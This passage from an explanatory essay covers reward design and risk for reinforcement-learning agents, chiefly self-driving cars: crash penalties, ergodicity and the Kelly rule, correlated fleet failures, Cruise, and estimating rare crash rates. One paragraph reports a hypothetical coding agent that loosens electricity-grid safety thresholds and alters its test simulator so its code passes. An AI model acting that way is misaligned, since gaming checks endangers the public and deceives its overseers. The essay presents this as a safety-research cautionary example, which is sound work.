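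Ordinary rewards also need a dollar value. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* covers the value of delays and time savings. Suppose, for illustration, that an hour of travel time is worth $20. One death is then worth as much as 580,000 hours, or 66 years, of travel time. If the agent receives a reward every tenth of a second, the penalty for a death is about 21 billion times the value of the time saved in one step.

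At this price, saving ten minutes justifies at most a one in 3.5 million risk of death. This happens to be the rate of fatal accidents per trip in the seat-belt study by Slovic and colleagues. A trip with that risk is worth taking only if it is worth more than ten minutes of the traveller's time.

Most collisions kill no one, so the penalty for an average collision must be smaller than the penalty for a fatal one. If one in 200 were fatal, deaths would add $58,000 to the cost of an average collision, before injuries and repairs. If a kilometre of travel is worth 50 cents more to the passenger than staying at home, the formula $K = wD$ gives a break-even distance of 116,000 km per collision. If it is worth $5 more, the distance falls to 11,600 km. To derive an acceptable crash rate from an official value for a life, the designer therefore also has to decide what travel is worth.

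Knox and colleagues suggest expressing the whole reward in money, so that a designer can add up its parts without inventing weights. The designer then has to avoid counting the same loss twice, for example by including repairs in the collision penalty and also charging for them separately. Official monetary values also change. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew guidance on the value of a statistical life less than two years after publishing it, partly because it found the supporting evidence deficient.

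The penalty also extrapolates poorly from small risks to certain death. People who would pay $116 to avoid a small risk of death have not agreed to die for $11.6 million. An expected-return agent with this penalty treats the two trades as equivalent, so it would accept a certain death in exchange for any saving above $11.6 million. This hardly affects driving, because the savings on a single car trip never come close to that amount, but it would matter for an agent that controlled something much more valuable.

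### Why designers keep penalties small

Suppose a car receives a reward of 1 per kilometre and a penalty of 100,000 per crash. A beginner that crashes once per kilometre averages −99,999 per kilometre, while a parked car scores 0. The learning algorithm therefore teaches the car to stay parked. This is the right choice while the car drives so badly, but without practice it never improves. Abouelazm and colleagues report that an agent may also learn to remain stationary if progress has too little weight in the reward.

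Very large penalties can also destabilise training. If a car crashes once every 100,000 km and the penalty for each crash is 100,000, the standard deviation of the return from a single kilometre is about 316, although the ordinary reward is only 1. Many learning algorithms correct their predictions in proportion to the latest error, so one crash can change a neural network as much as many thousands of uneventful kilometres, and may disturb what the network had learned about ordinary driving. Dividing all rewards by 100,000 makes the numbers smaller but doesn't change the ratios between them.

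Designers who adjust a reward until training works will therefore tend to end up with a small penalty. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error, changing the weights or terms until the agent learned to drive satisfactorily. The resulting penalty suits a particular algorithm at a particular stage of training, but nobody chose it to reflect how bad a crash is.

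Knox and colleagues reply that designers should separate the true reward from temporary help for the learner. They could start training from a policy that drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it as the car improves. With a reward of 1 per kilometre, a penalty of 0.5 still makes driving worthwhile for a beginner that crashes every kilometre. Once the car crashes only every 1,000 km, that penalty lowers its average reward by only 0.0005 per kilometre, so improving further would gain it almost nothing, and the designer might raise the penalty to 500. At the end of training the penalty reaches its true value of 100,000, so the smaller penalties used earlier don't change which policy is optimal.

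This seems the right way to think about the problem, but Knox and colleagues did not test it. They leave showing that agents can learn from properly weighted rewards to future work. Raising the penalty also does not remove the noise at the end of training, when crashes are rare and each one carries the full penalty.

### A catastrophe that the reward leaves out

A reward may also contain no term for the catastrophe. The racing game's reward, for example, increases with speed along the track but has no term for collisions, so there is no crash weight to raise. Leaving an outcome out of the reward amounts to being indifferent to it. Knox and colleagues treated a missing term as a warning sign in their preprint, but listed it among the definite flaws in the 2023 journal version.

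Risk aversion also cannot make up for a harm that the reward omits. Suppose a delivery robot's reward covers delays and damage to the robot, but not injuries to cyclists. Two policies produce the same distribution of returns, but one of them injures a cyclist on every thousandth trip. An agent that maximises expected return is indifferent between them. So are an agent that maximises the expectation of a concave utility of the return and one that considers only the worst return, because all three compare policies only by their distributions of returns. If the dangerous policy is one second faster on every trip, all three prefer it.

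Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that this fault becomes more dangerous as agents become more capable. In their hypothetical example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and for code that passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This increases both its reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent could not have done this, because nobody would have accepted its code.

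*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures an agent's performance by the designer's true preferences, because the harm is visible only by that standard. It compares this performance with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, a baseline similar to the parked car in the driving test. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline without causing a catastrophe. How catastrophic a result is depends on how far performance falls towards the value of a world that has nothing to do with human preferences.

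A designer who foresees the trick with the thresholds can penalise it. Marklund and colleagues grant that this works for any particular failure, but they think there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They support this with a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences a safe reward must contain. In the simplest version of their model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, a fraction $q$ of outcomes is safe, and any given outcome is within the agent's reach with probability $\alpha$. For the agent to reach a safe outcome with probability $V > q$, the reward must contain at least

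$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left[V \log_2\frac{V}{q} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-q}\right]$$

bits of information about the true preferences. The expression in brackets reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The factor $1/\alpha$ is there because the outcome may be unattainable, so the reward has to identify many alternatives.

If one outcome in a thousand is safe and the agent should reach a safe one half the time, the expression in brackets is about 4 bits. If the agent can reach each outcome with a probability of one in a billion, the reward needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is a lot to write by hand but small for a modern dataset. But for the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the reward would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion that a safe reward is infeasible in practice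 depends on these rough guesses.

The argument also assumes that the agent can learn nothing about the safety of one outcome from the safety of another. This assumption fails for driving, because a penalty for hitting one pedestrian extends naturally to all pedestrians. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar outcomes that share the same value. In that case, the bound stays large only if every group is hard to reach. A car can almost always reach the group in which it stays parked and harms nobody, so $1/\alpha$ is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to a few bits. Random behaviour is also harmless in their examples, whereas a car that steers at random on a motorway is dangerous. The argument therefore applies better to an agent with wide powers over a complicated system than to a car.

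Marklund and colleagues suggest limiting how strongly the agent optimises its reward, either by keeping its policy close to one known to be harmless or by stopping its training early. They prove that, under a mild condition, some reward containing very little information can make such a limited agent more useful than no agent. They also recommend updating the reward while the agent is in use, but their theorem does not cover this because it assumes a reward fixed in advance. For the delivery robot, an update could add the missing penalty after the robot first injures a cyclist, but it would not prevent that injury.

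## One run, many runs and irreversible loss

Even if a reward weights every harm correctly, a designer still has to justify averaging it. A common justification is that although one trip may go much better or worse than expected, good and bad luck cancel out over many trips, so the agent's average return per trip is close to the expected return. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not rely on this argument, which holds only under conditions that catastrophes tend to break.

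### What the law of large numbers requires

Under the law of large numbers, the average of $n$ independent outcomes with the same finite mean falls within any chosen distance of that mean with a probability that approaches 1 as $n$ grows. If a single outcome has standard deviation $\sigma$ (a measure of its typical distance from the mean), the average has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.

The long-run average justifies maximising expected return only if there are many runs and bad luck in one does not make bad luck in the others more likely. The results must also add up, so that a gain in one run makes up for an equal loss in another. Finally, the chooser must survive each loss to take the next run.

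Someone who owns many agents in the two-state example can meet these conditions. The return of one risk-taking agent has a mean of 0.917 and a standard deviation of about 20. The average return of 10,000 independent agents has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.2, so their owner is almost certain to come out ahead, whereas the owner of a single agent is not. If the returns are present values of money, and the owner of many agents can invest the early profits to pay for the later losses, taking the risk makes sense for that owner, even though every agent ends up in the bad state.

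The economist Paul Samuelson thought that people often misread the law of large numbers. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, he describes offering his lunch companions a coin toss that paid $200 if they won and cost them $100 if they lost. One colleague refused but said he would accept 100 such bets. Together, the 100 bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and lose money overall only about once in 2,300 attempts.

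Samuelson proved that the colleague was inconsistent if he maximised expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach. He would refuse the last bet, whatever he had won so far. The 99th bet would then effectively be the last, so he would refuse that too, and so on back to the first. But refusing at every level of wealth is a strong assumption. Samuelson acknowledged that someone who would accept the bet when richer might reasonably accept a long sequence, and according to Ross (1999), behavioural economists find it implausible that anyone would turn down all 100 bets.

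Samuelson's distinction between adding risks and dividing them matters more here than the theorem. Going from one bet to 100 raises the standard deviation of the total from $150 to $1,500 and the largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000. The total becomes less certain even though the average result per bet becomes more certain. If the colleague instead takes 100 bets, each a hundredth of the original size, his expected gain stays at $50 but the standard deviation falls to $15. Similarly, an insurer that covers twice as many ships doubles its largest possible loss. It makes each of its owners safer by spreading the risk from the same ships among more owners.

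### When losses multiply

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) discusses a game in which gains and losses multiply. A player starts with 100 and stakes all their wealth on a fair coin each round. Heads adds 50% and tails removes 40%. The average gain is 5% a round, so expected wealth grows without limit.

After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, but three players out of four have lost money. One head and one tail multiply wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds the mean is about 13,150 and the median is 0.52. More than half of that mean comes from the roughly one in 62,000 players who get at least 71 heads.

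The bets are independent and the player can repeat them for ever, but the long run does not make up for the losses, because a player who loses 40% needs a 67% gain to recover, and no gain is large enough to recover from a 100% loss.

Pooling can turn the players' long-run loss into a gain if each tosses a separate coin and they divide their combined wealth equally after every round. It makes no difference if they all bet on the same coin. With separate coins, two players still lose about 0.2% a round in the long run, but three gain about 1.6%, and growth approaches 5% as more players join.

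### The Kelly rule

A player who can't pool risk with others can reduce it by staking less. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable telegraph line. If the odds are even and the tips are usually right, the gambler maximises expected capital by staking everything on every bet. But the gambler then loses everything the first time a tip is wrong, so a gambler who keeps betting this way will eventually go broke with probability 1.

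Kelly's rule is to stake the fraction that makes capital grow fastest in the long run. In the coin game, a player who stakes a fraction $\alpha$ each time has the long-run growth rate

$$g(\alpha) = \tfrac12 \ln(1 + 0.5\alpha) + \tfrac12 \ln(1 - 0.4\alpha),$$

which is highest at $\alpha = 0.25$.

| Share of wealth staked | Growth of the mean per round | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25% | 0.62% |
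| 50% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 100% | 5% | −5.1% |

Kelly's rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, as an agent with Daniel Bernoulli's utility function would, but Kelly's reason for it did not depend on how much the gambler values money. When a gambler reinvests his winnings, his wealth multiplies from bet to bet but its logarithm adds up, so the law of large numbers applies to the logarithm. If his wife lets him bet one dollar a week and forbids him to reinvest his winnings, the winnings add up instead, and Kelly advises him to maximise his expected gain.

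Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, describes a simulation of 700 bets in a row, each with an average return of 14% on the stake. Of 1,000 simulated gamblers who followed the Kelly rule with a starting wealth of 1,000, half finished with more than 17,000. But 13% finished no richer than they had started, and the unluckiest had 18 left. Staking half as much reduced the share who failed to make money to under 5%, but also cut the median to about 8,000.

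Samuelson's main objection to the rule was that not everyone's goal is long-run growth. In his 1979 paper *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, he granted that someone who maximises the mean logarithm of wealth will almost surely end up ahead of him over enough bets, but he was acting on his own taste for risk. A high probability of being ahead does not determine how bad the remaining outcomes are, or how much the gambler minds them. Kelly had similarly accepted that if the betting stops after a fixed number of rounds, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. Ziemba agrees with Samuelson's points but thinks the rule remains very useful in practice.

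### Peters and his critics

A process is ergodic if the average over time along one run equals the average over many parallel runs. The coin game is not ergodic. The physicist Ole Peters has drawn a much broader conclusion from such games. In a 2019 article in *Nature Physics*, he argued that economics had wrongly assumed ergodicity throughout, and that people should maximise the growth rate that one person experiences over time. Each of us has only one life, so on his view an average over parallel lives is irrelevant unless the people living them share what they get.

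In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), Peters and Murray Gell-Mann criticise the advice in a decision theory textbook that readers should repeat any game with a favourable expected value many times because their money is bound to increase. Peters and Gell-Mann are right on this point, since the coin game is a counterexample.

Peters's criticism of expected utility is weaker. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility applies to a single choice by a single person, so it assumes nothing about averages over time. A concave utility of wealth already deals with the coin game. Someone with logarithmic utility stakes a quarter of their wealth, as the Kelly rule recommends, and someone with the more cautious utility $-1/w$, where $w$ is wealth, stakes about an eighth. Someone with linear utility stakes everything and accepts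 almost certain ruin for a minute chance of an enormous fortune. That person is unusual but not mistaken about what will probably happen. In an earlier paper, *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, Peters acknowledges that his time average is mathematically equivalent to logarithmic utility, but he objects to the freedom to choose other utility functions because people could use it to justify recklessness.

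That freedom also allows greater caution. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, considers an investor who divides money between a safe asset and stocks that return five percentage points a year more on average, with a volatility of 20%. To maximise growth, the investor would put 125% of their wealth into stocks, borrowing the excess. An investor with five times the risk aversion of logarithmic utility would put in 25%. Under Peters's rule, the smaller share is a mistake, although many people with a pension to protect would prefer it.

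The growth rule can also be far too cautious. Doctor and colleagues give an example with $10,000 and three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round. Process B multiplies it by 10 with probability 0.9999 and otherwise divides it by $10^{200{,}000}$. The base-10 logarithm of wealth changes by −3 a round under A and by about −19 on average under B, so the growth rule selects A, even though A is certain to leave a thousandth of a cent and B leaves $10 million with a probability above 99.9%. B would do worse over an endless sequence, but the example has only three rounds.

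If B had any chance of destroying all wealth, however small, its growth rate would be minus infinity. The growth rule would therefore be as useless on a real road as an infinite crash penalty, because every option carries some risk of total loss and all of them would score minus infinity.

Peters also cites evidence about behaviour. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment in which people's choices were close to logarithmic utility when gains and losses multiplied, and close to linear when they added up. Doctor and colleagues, who discussed an early version, point out that only ten of 312 rounds counted towards each subject's final payment, and that multiplying gambles are harder to judge, which may make people more cautious. Even a perfect result about how people choose would not show that a designer should copy them.

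### Non-ergodic rewards in reinforcement learning

Standard learning algorithms also have trouble with the coin game. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023), Baumann, Peters and colleagues trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm. The agents did better than players who stake everything, but still ended with less than they began with.

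Researchers have tried several remedies. One is to use data to learn a transformation of the return whose changes are ergodic, such as the logarithm in the coin game, and to train the agent on those changes. With this transformation, PPO learned a winning policy. *Beyond expected value* (2025) instead estimates the growth rate directly from observed rewards, using a geometric mean over a sliding window, and adds it to the usual objective. A third remedy makes the agent face the same choice repeatedly within one training episode, so that its gains and losses compound during training. According to Baumann and colleagues, these methods have so far worked only in fairly simple environments, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft.

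Baumann and colleagues also apply the idea to irreversible loss. Their delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery, minus one per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% risk that someone in a crowd destroys the robot, while the safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, but a robot that always goes direct will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

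But the mistake comes from averaging over single trips, which leaves out the deliveries that a destroyed robot can no longer make, rather than from using an expectation. A robot that always takes the direct route makes, on average, 99 successful deliveries and earns 8,910 points over its lifetime. The safe route has the higher expected total over 23 or more trips.

Similarly, in the two-state example, every run under the risky policy eventually receives −10 at every step, and so does the average over many runs. The average over time in one run and the average over many runs differ at first but eventually match. A theorem of Baumann and colleagues guarantees this for any policy under which all runs settle into the same group of states without cycling. Both long-run averages favour playing safe, and the risk looks worthwhile only because of the discount factor. The averages can differ permanently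 if runs settle into different groups of states, for instance if chance decides whether the robot works in a small town or a big city.

For a company that can replace its robots, the direct route is the better choice if a replacement costs less than 910 points, because the route earns 9.1 more points per trip at a 1% risk of losing a robot. The long-run argument applies to the company because it can lose a robot and keep operating.

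### Why a fleet should minimise expected harm

A robotaxi company with many cars is in a similar position. Suppose its cars make 100 million independent trips a year, and it must choose between two versions of its driving software that cause equally severe injuries. Version A has one injury crash per 100,000 trips, and each crash injures four people. Version B has five injury crashes per 100,000 trips, and each crash injures one person.

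| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes per year | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| People injured per crash | 4 | 1 |
| People injured per year | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Standard deviation of the yearly total | 126 | 71 |

Version A injures 1,000 fewer people, and the difference is much too large to be luck. A risk-neutral agent chooses version A, but an agent averse to variation in single trips may not. If it penalises each trip by the square of the number injured, the average penalty per trip over 100,000 trips is 16 with version A and 5 with version B. Its caution about the worst trips therefore leads it to choose version B, even though that version injures 1,000 more people a year.

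This is the strongest argument for risk neutrality in driving. Injured people are no better off for having been in separate crashes, and if everyone is equally exposed, each person's risk is a fifth lower under version A. A passenger who knows this should want the company to minimise expected harm, however cautious she is about her own life.

The argument holds even if the company dislikes bad years more than proportionally. Suppose it squares the yearly total instead of the figure for each trip. The expected square is about 16 million for version A and 25 million for version B, so the company chooses version A. One crash adds so little to a total of thousands that the utility function is almost straight over that change, which is also why Samuelson's colleague should accept small enough bets. A designer who wants risk aversion has to decide whether it applies to the trip or to the fleet,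 since the two can lead to opposite choices.

### When all the cars fail together

Cars in a fleet run the same software, so their failures are not fully independent. If any two trips have a correlation of $\rho$, and each has standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of the average over $n$ trips is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

Only the second term vanishes as the fleet grows. With a correlation of just 0.01, the average over any number of trips is no more predictable than the average over 100 independent trips.

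Suppose the company is offered version C, which injures 3,500 people in an ordinary year. Each year there is also a 1% chance that an update contains a serious fault, which injures 40,000 more before engineers find it. The expected number of people injured is $3{,}500 + 0.01 \times 40{,}000 = 3{,}900$ a year, fewer than with version A, so a risk-neutral company switches. The company will probably go 50 years without such a fault, since the chance of that is about 60%. Buying more cars does not spread this risk, because if all of them receive the update, twice as many cars injure twice as many people.

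The company that squares its yearly total rejects version C because the expected square rises to about 31 million. Whether this is right depends on how bad a year with 43,500 injuries is. Going by the number injured alone, it is about 12 times as bad as a year with 3,500. If the harm in ordinary years is proportional to the number injured, version A is better only if the exceptional year is more than about 15 times as bad as a year with 3,500 injuries. It may well be, for example if hospitals cannot treat everyone. Otherwise, version C still has the better expected result, but the company can no longer say that the actual result over its trips will be close to the average.

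### Cruise

A single trip can affect all the others, as happened at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

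Every Cruise car had the same fault. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. In November, with the whole fleet off the road, the company recalled the software in all 950 cars. In its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, Cruise estimated that without the fix a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. In December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

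The collision was only part of why the business ended. The California regulator also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, and Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with NHTSA. General Motors said it withdrew because of competition and the time and money needed to expand. Still, one car's collision took the whole fleet out of service, including cars that had driven safely that night.

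The larger a company's fleet, the sooner one of its cars is likely to cause an event that shuts the company down. If each car has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing such an event, a company with one car can expect to operate for about 2,700 years, and a company with 950 cars for less than three. Each car models only its own passengers and surroundings, so a reward suited to a single trip leaves out the loss to the rest of the fleet.

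The designer can include that loss and still maximise expected return. If the enterprise is worth $10 billion, a one-in-100-million chance per trip of ending it has an expected cost of $100, more than most taxi fares. Including that cost requires treating the whole fleet as the agent and its closure as an absorbing state. The designer also has to estimate the probability of such a closure, which few companies could measure from their own experience because a company stops collecting data once it has closed.

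## Estimating an average that rare events decide

A company can at least count ordinary crashes, because it keeps driving after them, but if they are rare, it must drive a very long way before the count is informative. An agent that knows the true probabilities can compute the expected return from Bellman's equation, but one that learns from experience can only average the returns it has observed. When rare crashes largely determine the expected return, that average can be far from the true value, even if maximising expected return is the right criterion and the reward is correct.

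### When the sample contains no crash

Suppose each trip earns 1, a crash costs 2 million, and a car crashes once per million trips. The expected return is $1 - 2 = -1$ per trip, so the car should stay parked. A learner that makes 100,000 trips sees no crash with probability

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905.$$

| Crashes in 100,000 trips | Probability | Average return per trip |
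|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 1 |
| 1 | 9.0% | −19 |
| 2 or more | 0.5% | −39 or lower |

No sample of this size can give an average near −1. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages −1 over all possible samples, but a learner has only one sample. Nine learners in ten conclude that driving has a positive average return, and the tenth estimates an average loss at least 19 times the true one. So the complaint that expected return overlooks rare disasters is true of most learners' estimates of it.

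### How many crashes an estimate needs

If crashes are independent, the number in a large sample typically differs from its expected value by about the square root of that value. With 100 expected crashes, the typical error is 10 crashes, or 10%. At one crash per million trips, the learner needs 100 million trips to expect 100 crashes, and its estimate will still be within 10% only about two times in three. To be within 10% with 95% confidence, it needs about 384 crashes.

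Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, give a more cautious formula. To estimate a probability $p$ to within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its value, with a chance of at most $\alpha$ of missing, it is enough to have

$$n = \frac{1-p}{p\,\varepsilon^2\,\alpha}$$

trials. For $p = 10^{-6}$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is 2 billion trips. The number is larger than 384 million because it comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution and so gives a loose bound. In both calculations, a crash ten times as rare needs ten times as many trips.

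In the two-state example, catastrophe is much more common, but the decision is close. The agent should take the risky action if the probability of catastrophe is 1%, and the safe one if it is above 1.11%. For the gap between those two values to equal two standard errors, the agent needs to take the risky action about 32,000 times, and about 320 of those lead to the bad state. Because the agent can't leave that state, it can collect this much experience only in a simulator or from many separate runs.

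### The rule of three

A record with no crashes still puts an upper limit on the crash rate. A car with crash probability $p$ per trip completes $n$ independent trips safely with probability about $e^{-np}$, which falls to 5% when $np = \ln 20 \approx 3$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ after $n$ safe trips is therefore about $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three. After 100,000 safe trips, the limit is three in 100,000, which is 30 times the true rate in the example above.

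Showing with 95% confidence that a car crashes less than once per million trips takes about 3 million trips without a crash. A car that averages exactly one crash per million trips passes this test 5% of the time, so a car that is only slightly safer will probably fail even though it meets the standard. A car that is ten times safer passes about 74% of the time. If one crash happens during the test, the required total rises to about 4.7 million trips.

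The rule assumes that the crash probability stays the same throughout. Strictly, a software update or a new city starts the count again.

### Kalra and Paddock's miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, estimates that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The rule of three accounts for the lower end. American roads then had about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse. Estimating such a rate to within 5%, with 95% confidence, would take about 140 billion miles, with some 1,500 deaths over that distance.

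Self-driving fleets of the time would have needed decades or centuries to drive enough miles. GlobalSpec reported Paddock as saying that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Automotive Fleet's *New testing methods urged for self driving cars* reported him as saying that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions. An average human driver would cause about 0.1 deaths over 10 million miles, so covering that distance without a death is little evidence that a self-driving car is safe. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

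A contributor to a mailing list on system safety objects, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that this treats mileage as the only thing known about the car. Engineers take many precautions when developing a vehicle, so the useful question is how much driving adds to the confidence they already have. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a car crashes once per million trips and a 90% chance that it crashes once per 10 million. After 3 million safe trips, their probability for the worse rate falls to about 0.7%. If they had started at 50%, it would still be about 6%. The contributor grants that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

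### What robotaxi data now show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 200 times the total that Paddock cited. That is more than enough to estimate the overall rate of crashes of all kinds.

The most careful outside analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covers an earlier part of that record. This preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examines federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies must report contacts too slight for any human driver to mention, so comparing these reports directly with police records would be unfair. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each incident's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Their answer was yes or possibly for 159 of the 736 crashes.

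Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles of driving. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years on the same kinds of road. The Waymo rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent.

The same data include too few crashes of some kinds to give precise rates. Waymo cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one, but the 95% interval is about 0.4 to 3.7 times the human rate. Waymo now has data from more than five times as many miles and counts nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected from its human benchmark. The company did this analysis itself and counted a different set of crashes, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

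Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, which is about three where human drivers would have had 58. A count of three has a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 is 85% below the human benchmark.

Several things limit these comparisons. Human crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers, so a car with a lower rate is not necessarily as safe as a careful driver. About half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, though Waymo points out that airbag deployments, which don't depend on passengers, fell by about as much as injuries. The comparisons exclude motorways, and the cities have mild weather. Other companies publish few or no mileage figures, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

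Changes in reporting can also look like changes in safety. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) gives Waymo's rate as about 57 reported crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026. Some of this fall is probably due to a rule change in June 2025, when the federal regulator raised the amount of damage that makes a crash reportable.

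### What the data can say about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million. At that rate, human drivers would average 1.1 in 50 million miles and have a 33% chance of none. By the rule of three, zero fatal crashes in 50 million miles rules out only rates above 0.06 per million, nearly three times the human rate.

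At the human rate, about six fatal crashes would be expected over 271.3 million miles. The Los Angeles Times describes two in that period that involved driverless Waymos, one in San Francisco and one in Arizona, and a later one in Dallas. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them, but the human rate also includes drivers who were not at fault, so both crashes in the period should be compared with the expected six. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 4% to 120% of the human rate. This calculation is rough because the newspaper's list may be incomplete and the human rate comes from earlier years and a different mix of places. The result is consistent with Waymo's statement that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, which it does not report separately.

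Indirect evidence is more encouraging. If deaths fell in the same proportion as serious injuries, Waymo's cars would be much less deadly than human drivers, but the two might not fall together. In explaining its severity categories, Waymo describes a hypothetical technology that causes very few serious injuries but does cause deaths, and so would look safe to anyone who counted only the injuries. The company has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the accuracy of the simulation, and they cover only crashes that human drivers had, so they cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only a computer would make.

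Driving more miles does little to help estimate the probability of a fault that all the cars share. Version C of the robotaxi software had a 1% chance of such a fault per year. Three years without one count as only three observations, however many millions of miles the cars drive. With so few observations, the rule of three cannot exclude even a yearly probability of 60%.

### Making rare events common in simulation

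A designer who cannot wait for 100 crashes on the road can produce them in a simulator. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent, then weights each simulated trip to correct for the change.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on one trip in 10,000, and the car hits one such pedestrian in 100. The crash probability is one in a million. The designer now makes a pedestrian step out on half of the simulated trips, and gives each of these trips a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$. In 20,000 trips there are about 100 crashes, and the estimate is

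$$\frac{100 \times 0.0002}{20{,}000} = 10^{-6}.$$

This is as precise as an estimate from 100 million ordinary trips.

The weights are correct only if pedestrians step out on one trip in 10,000. If they step out ten times as often, the estimate is ten times too low, and further simulation will not reveal the error. The method also leaves out causes the designer did not think of. If a sensor fault causes one further crash per million trips, 20,000 simulated trips have only a 2% chance of including such a crash, so the designer will usually report half the true crash rate. Lam and Meesena call such schemes "double-edged swords", since a badly designed one can perform very poorly.

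In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) applied importance sampling to an agent that learns the values of states. A simulator produces rare events more often than they occur in the real world, and the agent multiplies its updates by weights that correct for the difference. They proved that the values still converge. Their method assumes that the agent's actions do not affect how often the rare events occur. That assumption roughly holds for a pedestrian stepping into the road, but not for a crash, which depends on the car's speed.

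The designer often does not know which situations are dangerous. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato and colleagues (2018) used a program to search for them. A well-trained agent fails too rarely to guide the search, so they trained a predictor on the failures of weaker versions of the same agent. They then tested the final agent mostly in situations the predictor rated as dangerous, and weighted the results to keep the estimated failure rate unbiased. In simulated driving and simulated humanoid control, this method found failures orders of magnitude faster than random testing. The gain depends on the final agent failing in situations like those where the weaker versions failed, and the search can miss new kinds of failure.

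In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) instead trained the simulated drivers around the car under test to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in front of it. These drivers learn nothing from the harmless moments that make up almost all ordinary traffic, so the training kept only the critical moments and joined them together. They tested a real car on tracks with simulated traffic around it and reported evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in ordinary traffic. At that speed, a test that would take 100 million ordinary trips would take between 1,000 and 100,000. To convert the results into a crash rate on real roads, the method needs an accurate model of how often human drivers make each manoeuvre, and it must not discard any critical moments.

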